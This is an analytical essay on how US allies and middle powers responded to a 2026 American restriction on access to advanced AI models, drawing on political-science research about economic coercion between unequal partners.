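The leaders of the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, met in Evian, France, a few days after the order. Human Events' *Trump admin will not give G7 allies access* (2026) relayed a report that the other six would get no exemption. The French president, Emmanuel Macron, welcomed that the US recognized advanced models could be dangerous but called its response "strictly nationalist", according to Newsday (2026). He said he had pleaded forcefully for access, and warned that American AI companies would be worth less if they could turn off their products like a light switch. Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026) reports that he explored giving "trusted partners" in allied countries access to the models.

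Politico's *West plays nice on AI in bid to shut out China* (2026) describes a gentler meeting. It quotes Arthur Mensch, head of the French developer Mistral, as saying that the leaders and executives did not address the suspension "head-on" over lunch. The EU also avoided confrontation and called for closer cooperation on AI security. The leaders agreed to work on common standards for the most advanced models, an idea that OpenAI's Sam Altman supported. Mensch was wary because American companies could write the standards themselves and use them to secure their position abroad.

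There is little evidence that the allies' appeals brought the models back. Anthropic and the Commerce Department settled the matter between themselves, and commentators gave more credit to industry complaints and fears that foreign competitors would catch up. Macron's commercial argument was probably the allies' best, since American developers earn a growing share of their revenue abroad and could make the same argument in Washington.

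Politicians in allied countries mostly concluded that their countries needed more AI of their own. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI to electricity and said that whoever controls such infrastructure can unplug it. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, wanted the EU to pool computing power with Canada, Australia, Singapore and Britain. Although the American order was a safety measure, it led Tom Tugendhat, a former British security minister, to complain that Britain had put safety ahead of building its own capacity.

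On 3 June the European Commission had already proposed a package of laws on chips, cloud computing and AI, with a target of €422 billion in total investment over ten years. It has not said exactly where the money will come from. The package would leave about 90 per cent of public cloud contracts open to suppliers from anywhere. Cristina Caffarra, an economist who campaigns for European technology, called it "very feeble" and said the Commission had weakened it under American pressure.

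Some customers may prefer Chinese models. CEPA, a Washington think tank, argues that the shutdown pushed European and Asian buyers to look for more reliable suppliers, and the Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* makes a similar prediction. If they are right, an order meant to keep a powerful model from America's adversaries has also helped Chinese developers find customers.

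### Britain's testing institute

Britain also risked losing the access it needs to test models. Its AI Security Institute tests the most capable models, often before their release, and relies on developers to provide them voluntarily. In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give the institute new models until American officials had reviewed them. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, citing Politico, reports that Anthropic did not give the institute its Claude Mythos 5.1 model, saying it was available only to certain American organisations. The institute had still been able to test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

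The news came as the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, was in New York offering Britain as an "honest broker" on AI between other countries. President Trump dismissed worldwide AI regulation as a "globalist scheme", according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. British officials played the matter down and said they were working closely with the Americans.

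The administration reversed its request within weeks, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026), a Reuters report. British restraint may have made that easier, since Washington could change its mind without appearing to back down. But the American position on safety was also shifting, and the White House did not explain the reversal.

### Negotiating for guaranteed access

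Woodward and Rogoyski want dependent states to negotiate guarantees of access to American models, much as they do for energy and defence supplies. Their argument is roughly that advanced AI is becoming important for defending a country's computer networks, yet the United States can withdraw it within days. In their view, the exemptions of June 2026 show that officials can restore access selectively, so the terms are negotiable. The agreement they propose would include published criteria for any restriction, prior consultation, exemptions for allies and some remedy if Washington breaks the agreement.

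A promise of this kind is only as reliable as the United States' reasons for keeping it. Woodward and Rogoyski cite GPS, an example that counts against their own proposal. For years, until 2000, the American military deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate, and it could still deny the service in a crisis after that. European governments had been American allies for decades, yet they paid for their own satellite system because they could not fully believe any assurance.

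They suggest tying the guarantees to things the United States needs from others, such as Dutch lithography machines and Taiwan's chip factories. This linkage can work in both directions. The United Arab Emirates obtained a framework for a huge AI data centre campus, but had to accept American export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China. A country that asks for guaranteed access should expect Washington to ask for similar concessions.

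### Partial self-reliance

The same authors think that almost no other country can afford to compete with the leading American and Chinese developers. The cost of the final training run for a leading model has multiplied by about 3.5 each year since 2020. A cluster of 100,000 AI chips costs $3 billion to $5 billion. Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer draws about 5 megawatts, and a single cluster for training leading models draws some 25 to 35 times as much.

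A country can still build what a leading developer built a year or so earlier, because better methods halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. It can also use open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that countries invest in the parts of independence they can afford.

| What the country controls | What it needs | Rough cost |
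|---|---|---|
| Running AI models | Its own computers for government and essential services | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars |
| Data and rules | Legal power over data and the right to audit AI systems | Modest, mostly for laws and institutions |
| National models | Open-weight models adapted to local languages and needs | Less than $10 million per model |
| Testing and skills | Independent evaluators and trained staff | Tens of millions of dollars a year |

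This improves the junior partner's outside option in bargaining. An allied hospital or power company that can switch to a weaker model loses some quality when Washington cuts it off, but it can keep working. The loss depends on the task. In July, British and American government testers tried Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, on a simulated attack on a company network. It completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. Much everyday defensive work is easier than that, so a weaker model would often be good enough.

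Open-weight models also have problems. Kimi K3's developer recommends running it on at least 64 specialised chips, so a downloaded copy is useless to a country without suitable computers. In July the US government was also reportedly considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise governments to keep copies of the models they rely on instead of using them through a hosting service. Building data centres does not remove foreign dependence either. About 70 per cent of the national AI projects in one index have a foreign partner, usually American.

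Woodward and Rogoyski argue against dismissing the June 2026 export order as an aberration, because governments tend to reuse a power once they have shown that it works. The request concerning Britain's institute a few months later supports their argument, although its quick reversal suggests that allies can sometimes get such decisions changed. Preparing a fallback is worth the money even if another shutdown is unlikely, because it also protects against bankruptcies, price rises and technical failures.

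### Support in return for a share

Forethought, a research organisation, has proposed that middle powers support the United States in AI in return for a share of the benefits. If an American lead is likely whatever they do, and they can help make it larger or more secure, they would do better to trade that help than to oppose a project they cannot stop. They could offer chipmaking equipment, electricity, sites for data centres or diplomatic backing.

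The difficulty is that allies would help now, while the largest benefits would come later, when the United States might need them much less. The AGI clause between OpenAI and Microsoft shows that terms meant to take effect later may not last until then. Allies could reduce this risk by giving their support in stages and taking some of the benefits early, for example as shares in AI companies or computing capacity on their own soil. They would still have to trust the United States not to seize or switch off what it had promised, which the June 2026 export order made harder.

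### Countries as brokers

*Brokerage in the Black Box* (Tran, 2026) argues that countries with technical skill and ties to both the United States and China, such as South Korea, Singapore and India, could gain influence over AI rules by offering testing that both powers respect. Even an AI model's developers cannot fully explain how it reaches its answers, so regulators rely on audits, certificates and companies' testing records, much as they approve medicines without knowing exactly how each one works. Tran sees a role for a third country because the two powers cannot reliably check each other's claims about AI.

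She writes that such countries use their position by delaying a choice between the American and Chinese systems, aligning with one side on only some issues, and translating between the two sides' standards.

The argument assumes that both great powers want a mediator and will let it examine their models. Britain's experience casts doubt on this. Its institute had one of the best reputations in the field but still lost early access to a model in September at Washington's request. As a close American ally, Britain is a less natural mediator with China than the countries Tran studied, but Singapore or India would find it even harder to persuade the White House to share an unreleased American model. Mediation looks more promising for work that doesn't require access to unreleased models, such as agreeing on common test methods or ways to report accidents.

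### A coalition against superintelligence

Conjecture and ControlAI, two AI safety organisations, have a much more ambitious plan, in which middle powers would form a coalition to prevent anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The coalition would take effect once its members accounted for 20 per cent of world GDP and population, and it would restrict trade with countries that went ahead with development. The case for the plan rests on three assumptions: superintelligence would endanger every country, the coalition's trade is valuable enough to change American and Chinese decisions, and the members would stick together under pressure.

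The activation threshold means that no country has to confront a great power alone, but it is hard to meet. The EU, Japan, Britain, Canada, South Korea and Australia together have less than a tenth of the world's people. The coalition would therefore also need India or several other very populous countries, whose governments may care more about gaining access to AI than about stopping it.

In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Anton Leicht rejects the plan, though he credits Conjecture and ControlAI with being honest about how much force it would need. As he reads it, middle powers would threaten to sabotage an ally's critical digital infrastructure. He thinks governments with such different politics would never agree to a plan that commits them fully and leaves no way to back out.

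He also sees great rewards for any member that defects. Suppose there are ten members, each of which values preventing superintelligence at 100 and loses 4 through reduced trade and retaliation. If each member raises the chance of success by one percentage point, the full coalition is worth 10 to every member, more than the 4 each loses. But a member that leaves gives up only 1 and saves 4, so each is tempted to leave. If one member leaving would end the coalition, that member would give up the full 10, so everyone has a reason to stay. The United States could then offer one member a benefit worth 7. With the 4 saved, that member would gain 11 by leaving, more than the 10 it gives up.

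Supporters can answer that these numbers depend on how seriously governments take the danger. A government that expected superintelligence to kill its citizens would value prevention far more highly, and its threats would be easier to believe. Leicht replies that nobody has had much success in persuading governments of this. But he accepts that countries with a strong position in the chip industry have real leverage. In his view, using it would be "economically suicidal", but they might do so if AI damaged them badly enough. A threat that is not credible today could therefore become credible after some years of economic decline or a major accident.

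### Leicht's wider criticism

Leicht objects to almost every attempt to influence American AI developers from outside, including European regulation and a campaign at the United Nations for international "red lines". He thinks such efforts worked best when technical officials could negotiate them with little public attention. AI is now a major political issue, and the US government watches closely for foreign rules on its companies. He expects a developer that finds a European requirement too burdensome to ask Washington for help. The Commission's inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic, which have continued so far, are a test of that prediction.

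Leicht also believes that these campaigns harm the people who run them. American safety advocates have to defend themselves against the charge of importing European regulation. Middle-power governments distrust advocates who want them to use their limited influence for the world's benefit. He would prefer that safety experts help these countries protect themselves against misuse, prepare for economic disruption and develop a national AI strategy.

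The reactions to the June order mostly support him on national interest, because allied politicians talked far more about dependence than about whether the model was safe. They are less clear on the damage to safety advocates in America. The American government itself withdrew Fable 5, and in October Trump's new AI task force said that developers must report security incidents involving their models. Caution is harder to dismiss as a European import when the American government practises it. However, Trump's reply to Burnham shows that he still rejects international versions of the same idea.

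Researchers also disagree about how far European rules reach. Some think companies can sell the same model everywhere and supply the extra paperwork only in Europe. Others think the safety measures in the EU's Code of Practice apply to the model itself, so companies that sign it will probably follow them worldwide. If the second group is right, Europe has more influence than Leicht allows, but only over measures that a developer cannot easily switch off for other markets.

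### What twenty jurisdictions have enacted

Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues considered Leicht's criticism hard to judge because nobody had recorded in detail what middle powers require (*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, 2026). They searched laws, guidance, strategies and proposals in twenty jurisdictions, counting the EU as one, for four kinds of provision: assessment of large-scale risks, testing and verification, prohibitions, and reporting of serious incidents.

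| Question | Finding as of 30 July 2026 |
|---|---|
| How many address at least three of the four areas? | 16 of 20 |
| How many address all four? | 11 |
| How many have more than one provision in each area? | 5 |
| What share of the provisions are in binding law? | 22 per cent |
| How many outside the EU legally require a model developer to evaluate its model? | None |

The jurisdictions use similar language, but few of them impose duties on the companies that build the models. Their prohibitions concern what people do with AI almost four times as often as what a model can do, so authorities usually cannot act until someone misuses a model. About four in five of the responsible bodies received their mandates before governments began regulating general-purpose AI separately. Kenya and Nigeria may soon go further, as they are drafting some of the most demanding rules for AI providers in the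 sample.

A count of provisions does not measure how well they work, and one strict law may matter more than a dozen guidelines. Still, governments that have not yet required a developer to test its model seem a long way from restricting trade with the United States to stop superintelligence. The brokers Tran proposes would have somewhat more to build on, because many middle powers have set up bodies to study advanced models, though almost none of these bodies can act on what they find.

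Schwab and colleagues argue that governments can close many of these gaps at home, without waiting for an international agreement on which AI abilities to prohibit. A legal duty to submit new models for testing would free a body like Britain's institute from relying on developers' goodwill. It would also have forced Anthropic in September to choose between breaking British law, defying the White House and keeping its model out of Britain.

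## What systematic studies find about pressure between allies

Political scientists have looked for patterns across many disputes between unequal partners, mostly over trade, military bases and nuclear weapons. They find that allies tend to concede more to economic pressure than adversaries do, and that most concessions come before the dominant partner imposes any penalty. They have done much less research on companies.

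### How weak allies win

In *The Big Influence of Small Allies* (1971), the political scientist Robert Keohane asked how weak countries gained so much influence over the United States. Using examples from Cold War diplomacy, he found that besides negotiating formally with Washington, allies dealt separately with parts of the American government that wanted something from them, such as the armed forces, and courted American voters and interest groups. These tactics worked because American leaders thought they needed almost every ally against communism. James's *Influencing the United States* updates Keohane's list fifty years later and adds "bonding", or building close political and institutional ties.

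Keohane's article is a good guide to what an ally can try, but it can't show how often the tactics work, because he chose countries that had been influential and did not count the failures.

In *Power and Tactics in International Negotiation* (1988), Habeeb asked why weak states sometimes get good terms from strong ones. He distinguished a state's overall power, such as its army and economy, from its power on the issue being negotiated. Power on the issue depends on how much each side wants a settlement, how far it can get what it wants without the other's agreement, and what alternatives it has to negotiating.

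One of Habeeb's cases was the Cod Wars, a series of fishing disputes between Britain and Iceland. Iceland had no navy to match Britain's, but its economy depended on fish, its patrol boats could cut British trawlers' nets, and NATO needed its air base. Britain accepted Iceland's 200-mile fishing limit in 1976. The book's other main cases were the Panama Canal talks and the negotiations over American bases in Spain. The cases are few and their outcomes were already known, which makes it easy to conclude that the winner had more power on the issue.

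A later collection, *Power and Negotiation*, compared nine negotiations, six of them clearly unequal. It found that equals took far longer to reach agreement because they spent much of their time defending their status. Unequal partners may therefore settle faster, though a quick settlement can also mean that one side gave in.

### Why public disputes mislead

These books examine negotiations that left a record, so they miss the many demands that go unrecorded because the weaker side gives way at once and neither government wants to talk about it.

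Suppose a great power makes the same demand of 100 allies. Eighty care little about the matter and give in privately. The other 20 refuse, their disputes become public, and 4 of them give in after the great power punishes them. Anyone who studies only the public disputes will conclude that pressure works 20 per cent of the time, when it worked on 84 of the 100 allies.

Now suppose the great power makes its threat more believable, for instance by writing it into law. Another 12 allies decide privately that refusing is too risky, including the 4 that would have given in later. Only the 8 most determined refuse, and none of them yields.

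| | Doubtful threat | Believable threat |
|---|---|---|
| Allies that give in privately | 80 | 92 |
| Allies that refuse publicly | 20 | 8 |
| Refusers that give in later | 4 | 0 |
| Success rate in public disputes | 20% | 0% |
| Actual success rate | 84% | 92% |

The great power now gets its way more often, but outsiders see only the disputes it loses. Researchers call this a selection effect, because the cases they can observe differ systematically from those they cannot. New Zealand and Anthropic are well known because they refused, so they are poor evidence of what a typical junior partner does.

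The bias can also go in the opposite direction. A dominant partner may not bother to threaten an ally it expects to refuse, so some of the firmest junior partners never appear in the record either.

### How often threats work

Scholars long believed that economic sanctions rarely succeed. The standard database covered 116 episodes between 1914 and 1990 and put the success rate at 34 per cent. But only five of those episodes ended at the threat stage, before sanctions were imposed. *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion* (Drezner 2003) studied American demands on trade barriers, workers' rights and environmental protection, because US law requires officials to threaten sanctions formally in these disputes, which makes threats easier to find. It combined three existing datasets covering 195 episodes, most of them from the mid-1970s to the 1990s.

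| American demand | Ended with a threat | Significant concessions | Sanctions imposed | Significant concessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower trade barriers | 71 | 56% | 15 | 33% |
| Protect workers' rights | 26 | 58% | 7 | 0% |
| Protect the environment | 38 | 92% | 38 | 53% |
| All | 135 | 67% | 60 | 42% |

The US won significant concessions in 59 per cent of all the episodes, but counting only those in which it imposed sanctions would lower the figure to 42 per cent. A concession counted as significant only if the other country carried it out, so passing a law without enforcing it did not count.

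A junior partner can also use Drezner's figures to estimate roughly how likely punishment is. The United States imposed sanctions in 60 of the 105 episodes (57 per cent) in which the target made no significant concession at the threat stage. The risk for a country that refused outright was probably higher, because in some of the other 45 episodes the target may have bought time with laws it did not enforce.

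The study covers only American demands, none of which concerned military protection. In the trade cases, the difference between threats and imposed sanctions could be due to chance. The study also begins with official threats, so it misses countries that changed course after a quiet warning.

Other researchers have since built a larger database that includes threats. A 2013 analysis of this database by Bapat and colleagues found that threats of severe costs were far more effective than milder threats, according to *Using the Carrot as the Stick*, a study of US threats against countries that receive US aid.

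### Allies and adversaries

Drezner (1999) argues in *The Sanctions Paradox* that economic pressure sometimes works well and sometimes hardly at all because countries consider future disputes as well as the immediate cost. An adversary expects the other side to use any concession against it in the next dispute, so it holds out even when that is expensive. An ally expects fewer conflicts and has less reason to fear a reputation for weakness.

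He tested this idea with statistics on past sanctions, a comparison of Russia's dealings with the 14 other former Soviet republics, and two nuclear cases. Among the republics, Russia won larger concessions from its allies than from its adversaries. In the mid-1970s, the United States quietly threatened South Korea with economic penalties, and South Korea stopped trying to acquire nuclear weapons. In the early 1990s, North Korea would have suffered about as much from sanctions, but it held out until the United States offered economic benefits.

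The Russian cases also show how many disputes researchers can miss. Drezner found 39 Russian threats or uses of sanctions in the 1990s, of which 59 per cent succeeded, while a leading American database listed only five, of which 40 per cent succeeded. Pressure on allies is especially easy to overlook because both sides tend to keep it quiet, whereas adversaries publicise their disputes.

The choice of targets may explain part of the difference between allies and adversaries. In Drezner's model, a government threatens an ally only if sanctions would hurt the ally much more than the government, but it threatens an adversary even when its advantage is small. Allied cases therefore favour the dominant partner from the start. The model still predicts larger concessions from allies when the advantage is the same, but simple success rates exaggerate the difference.

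Drezner also treated expectations of conflict as fixed, though he acknowledged that sanctions might change them. If a dominant partner's repeated demands lead an ally to expect a new threat every few months, his reasoning implies that the ally would start to bargain like an adversary.

### Allies that wanted the bomb

Research on nuclear proliferation includes a case in which the dominant partner pressed its ally to be more cautious. *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint* (Gerzhoy 2015) examines why West Germany gave up its nuclear ambitions between 1954 and 1969. Drawing on archives and earlier histories, Gerzhoy concluded that Washington had to threaten to abandon West Germany and promise to stay if it complied. The usual explanation was that American protection made German nuclear weapons unnecessary, but Gerzhoy argued that protection was not enough because an ally can never be sure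 it will last. He expected such threats to work best on allies that depended heavily on American forces.

Gerzhoy noted that 12 of 27 countries under American protection explored or pursued nuclear weapons during the Cold War. This is strong evidence that protection alone did not remove the temptation, but his account of how the United States overcame it rests on one country. In *Article Review 50*, a favourable review, Miller (2016) asked how much reassurance an ally needs. West Germany became interested in nuclear weapons again after Washington dropped a plan for a shared NATO nuclear force, although large numbers of American troops remained there. Miller also wondered why allies did not foresee the pressure and avoid starting nuclear programmes.

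Miller's *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014) suggests that American sanctions did later slow the spread of nuclear weapons. It combines statistics on countries around the world from 1950 to 2000 with a new dataset of American sanctions and case studies of South Korea and Taiwan. Miller argues that laws passed by Congress in the 1970s made the threat of sanctions credible, and that countries relying on the United States for trade and protection then stopped launching nuclear programmes. According to Brown University's profile *Nicholas Miller*, nearly a dozen countries began programmes between 1960 and 1980. After 1980 only Iran and Iraq did, and neither depended much on the United States.

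In his 2018 book *Stopping the Bomb*, Miller found that sanctions against existing nuclear programmes worked in only 3 of 22 cases. The political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann argues in Saunders, Coe and colleagues (2019), *Roundtable XI-9*, that this count misses countries deterred by the threat of sanctions, just as judging speed limits by the number of speeding tickets misses drivers who slowed down. Sanctions did work against South Korea and Taiwan, which had started their programmes before the American threat was credible and so had not expected to be punished.

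The main difficulty is that other things changed at about the same time. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970, and a few years later supplier countries began to coordinate their limits on nuclear exports. Miller found the same pattern after accounting for which countries had joined the treaty. But as Fuhrmann points out, the treaty may also have influenced countries outside it, and a change in 1970 is hard to separate from one in 1976.

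Miller also finds historical evidence for the precedent effect. He argues that China's nuclear test in 1964 and India's in 1974 made American officials fear that one new nuclear power would lead to others. Officials had been willing to consider certain friendly countries having nuclear weapons, but came to oppose any new country having them. The change was not steady, since President Nixon took little interest in the spread of nuclear weapons between the two tests.

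Drezner and Miller disagree about how far Congress can make a president's threats believable. Drezner thinks that laws requiring sanctions do little, because nearly all of them let the president waive the sanctions or decide that no violation occurred. Pakistan's history supports him, since Washington set aside its objections to the Pakistani nuclear programme when it needed Pakistan's help after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in 1979. Such laws probably frighten most countries, but a junior partner that becomes useful enough can still hope for an exception.

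### New evidence on tariffs

*Economic Power in International Trade* (2026) tests whether states use economic pressure mainly where trade gives them the upper hand. It measures the inequality within each of the 3,160 possible pairs of eighty economies, then compares the full set with the pairs in which one state coerced the other. Very unequal pairs made up 31 per cent of all pairs but 71 per cent of the cases of coercion. In some cases the weaker side applied the pressure, as Pakistan did against India in 2019.

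The United States has an advantage over all 79 other economies in the study, but it does not concentrate its pressure on those where that advantage is greatest. A country's weakness therefore makes it an easier target but does not explain why Washington picks it. The study measures where coercion happens but not whether it works.

There is much less evidence on the results of the 2025 tariffs. *Geoeconomic Turn in the US-EU Relationship* (Ahmadi, 2026) reports that the European Union made significant concessions in its July 2025 trade deal to get a 15 per cent tariff. Indonesia, the Philippines and Japan also obtained lower tariffs than Trump had threatened, in return for commitments on defence and national security. *US Trade Deals Come With Defense Strings* (Vaswani, 2025) describes these commitments as vaguely worded and concludes that the pressure is working.

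Drezner counts a promise as a significant concession only once a country carries it out, so it is too early to say whether the recent American trade deals produced any. The Takshashila Institution (2026) reviewed 13 of these deals from May to December 2025, but it studied what Washington wanted and did not cover implementation. Csizmazia cites a report that the Supreme Court has since ruled against tariffs imposed under emergency powers. Partners now have less reason to keep promises they made to avoid those tariffs, though Washington can still impose tariffs under other laws.

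The pressure may also weaken American influence in the long run. Puri (2025), in *President Trump's tariffs increase pressure on allies to reduce security dependence*, reported that allies in Europe and the Pacific were questioning basic assumptions about their security arrangements. Gerzhoy's and Miller's findings both imply that American threats will work less well on these allies if they become less dependent. But allies need years to arrange new weapons and suppliers, so a government that wants quick concessions may not care.

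### From states to companies

Drezner's 1999 book contains some direct evidence about companies. When the United States has threatened foreign firms for doing business with its adversaries, the firms have often complied because the American market was worth more to them. Washington was more likely to back down when the firms' own governments made the matter a dispute between states. A company cannot get this kind of help when its dispute is with its own government.

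Companies also face pressures that states seldom do. Their government can change the laws they operate under, and a competitor can win a customer by accepting terms they refused. An investor can buy a company and drop its commitments without any public dispute. Success rates from studies of states are therefore a poor basis for predicting how often companies will hold out.

Habeeb's approach is easier to apply because a company's alternatives, determination and control over the outcome matter in any negotiation. His distinction also helps explain how a small supplier can have leverage over a superpower on one product and none on anything else.

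The implications of Drezner's argument about future disputes could depend on the company. A start-up that expects to be sold within a few years has little reason to protect its reputation for firmness, but an AI developer with many large customers has more, because conceding to one could set a precedent for the others.

Miller's findings suggest that some of the most important effects on companies will be invisible. A developer that relies on government contracts may never adopt a limit that could lose it those contracts, just as dependent countries stopped launching nuclear programmes. Quiet concessions are also harder to find in business than in diplomacy, because companies have no general duty to publish old contracts and emails and may disclose them only if someone sues.
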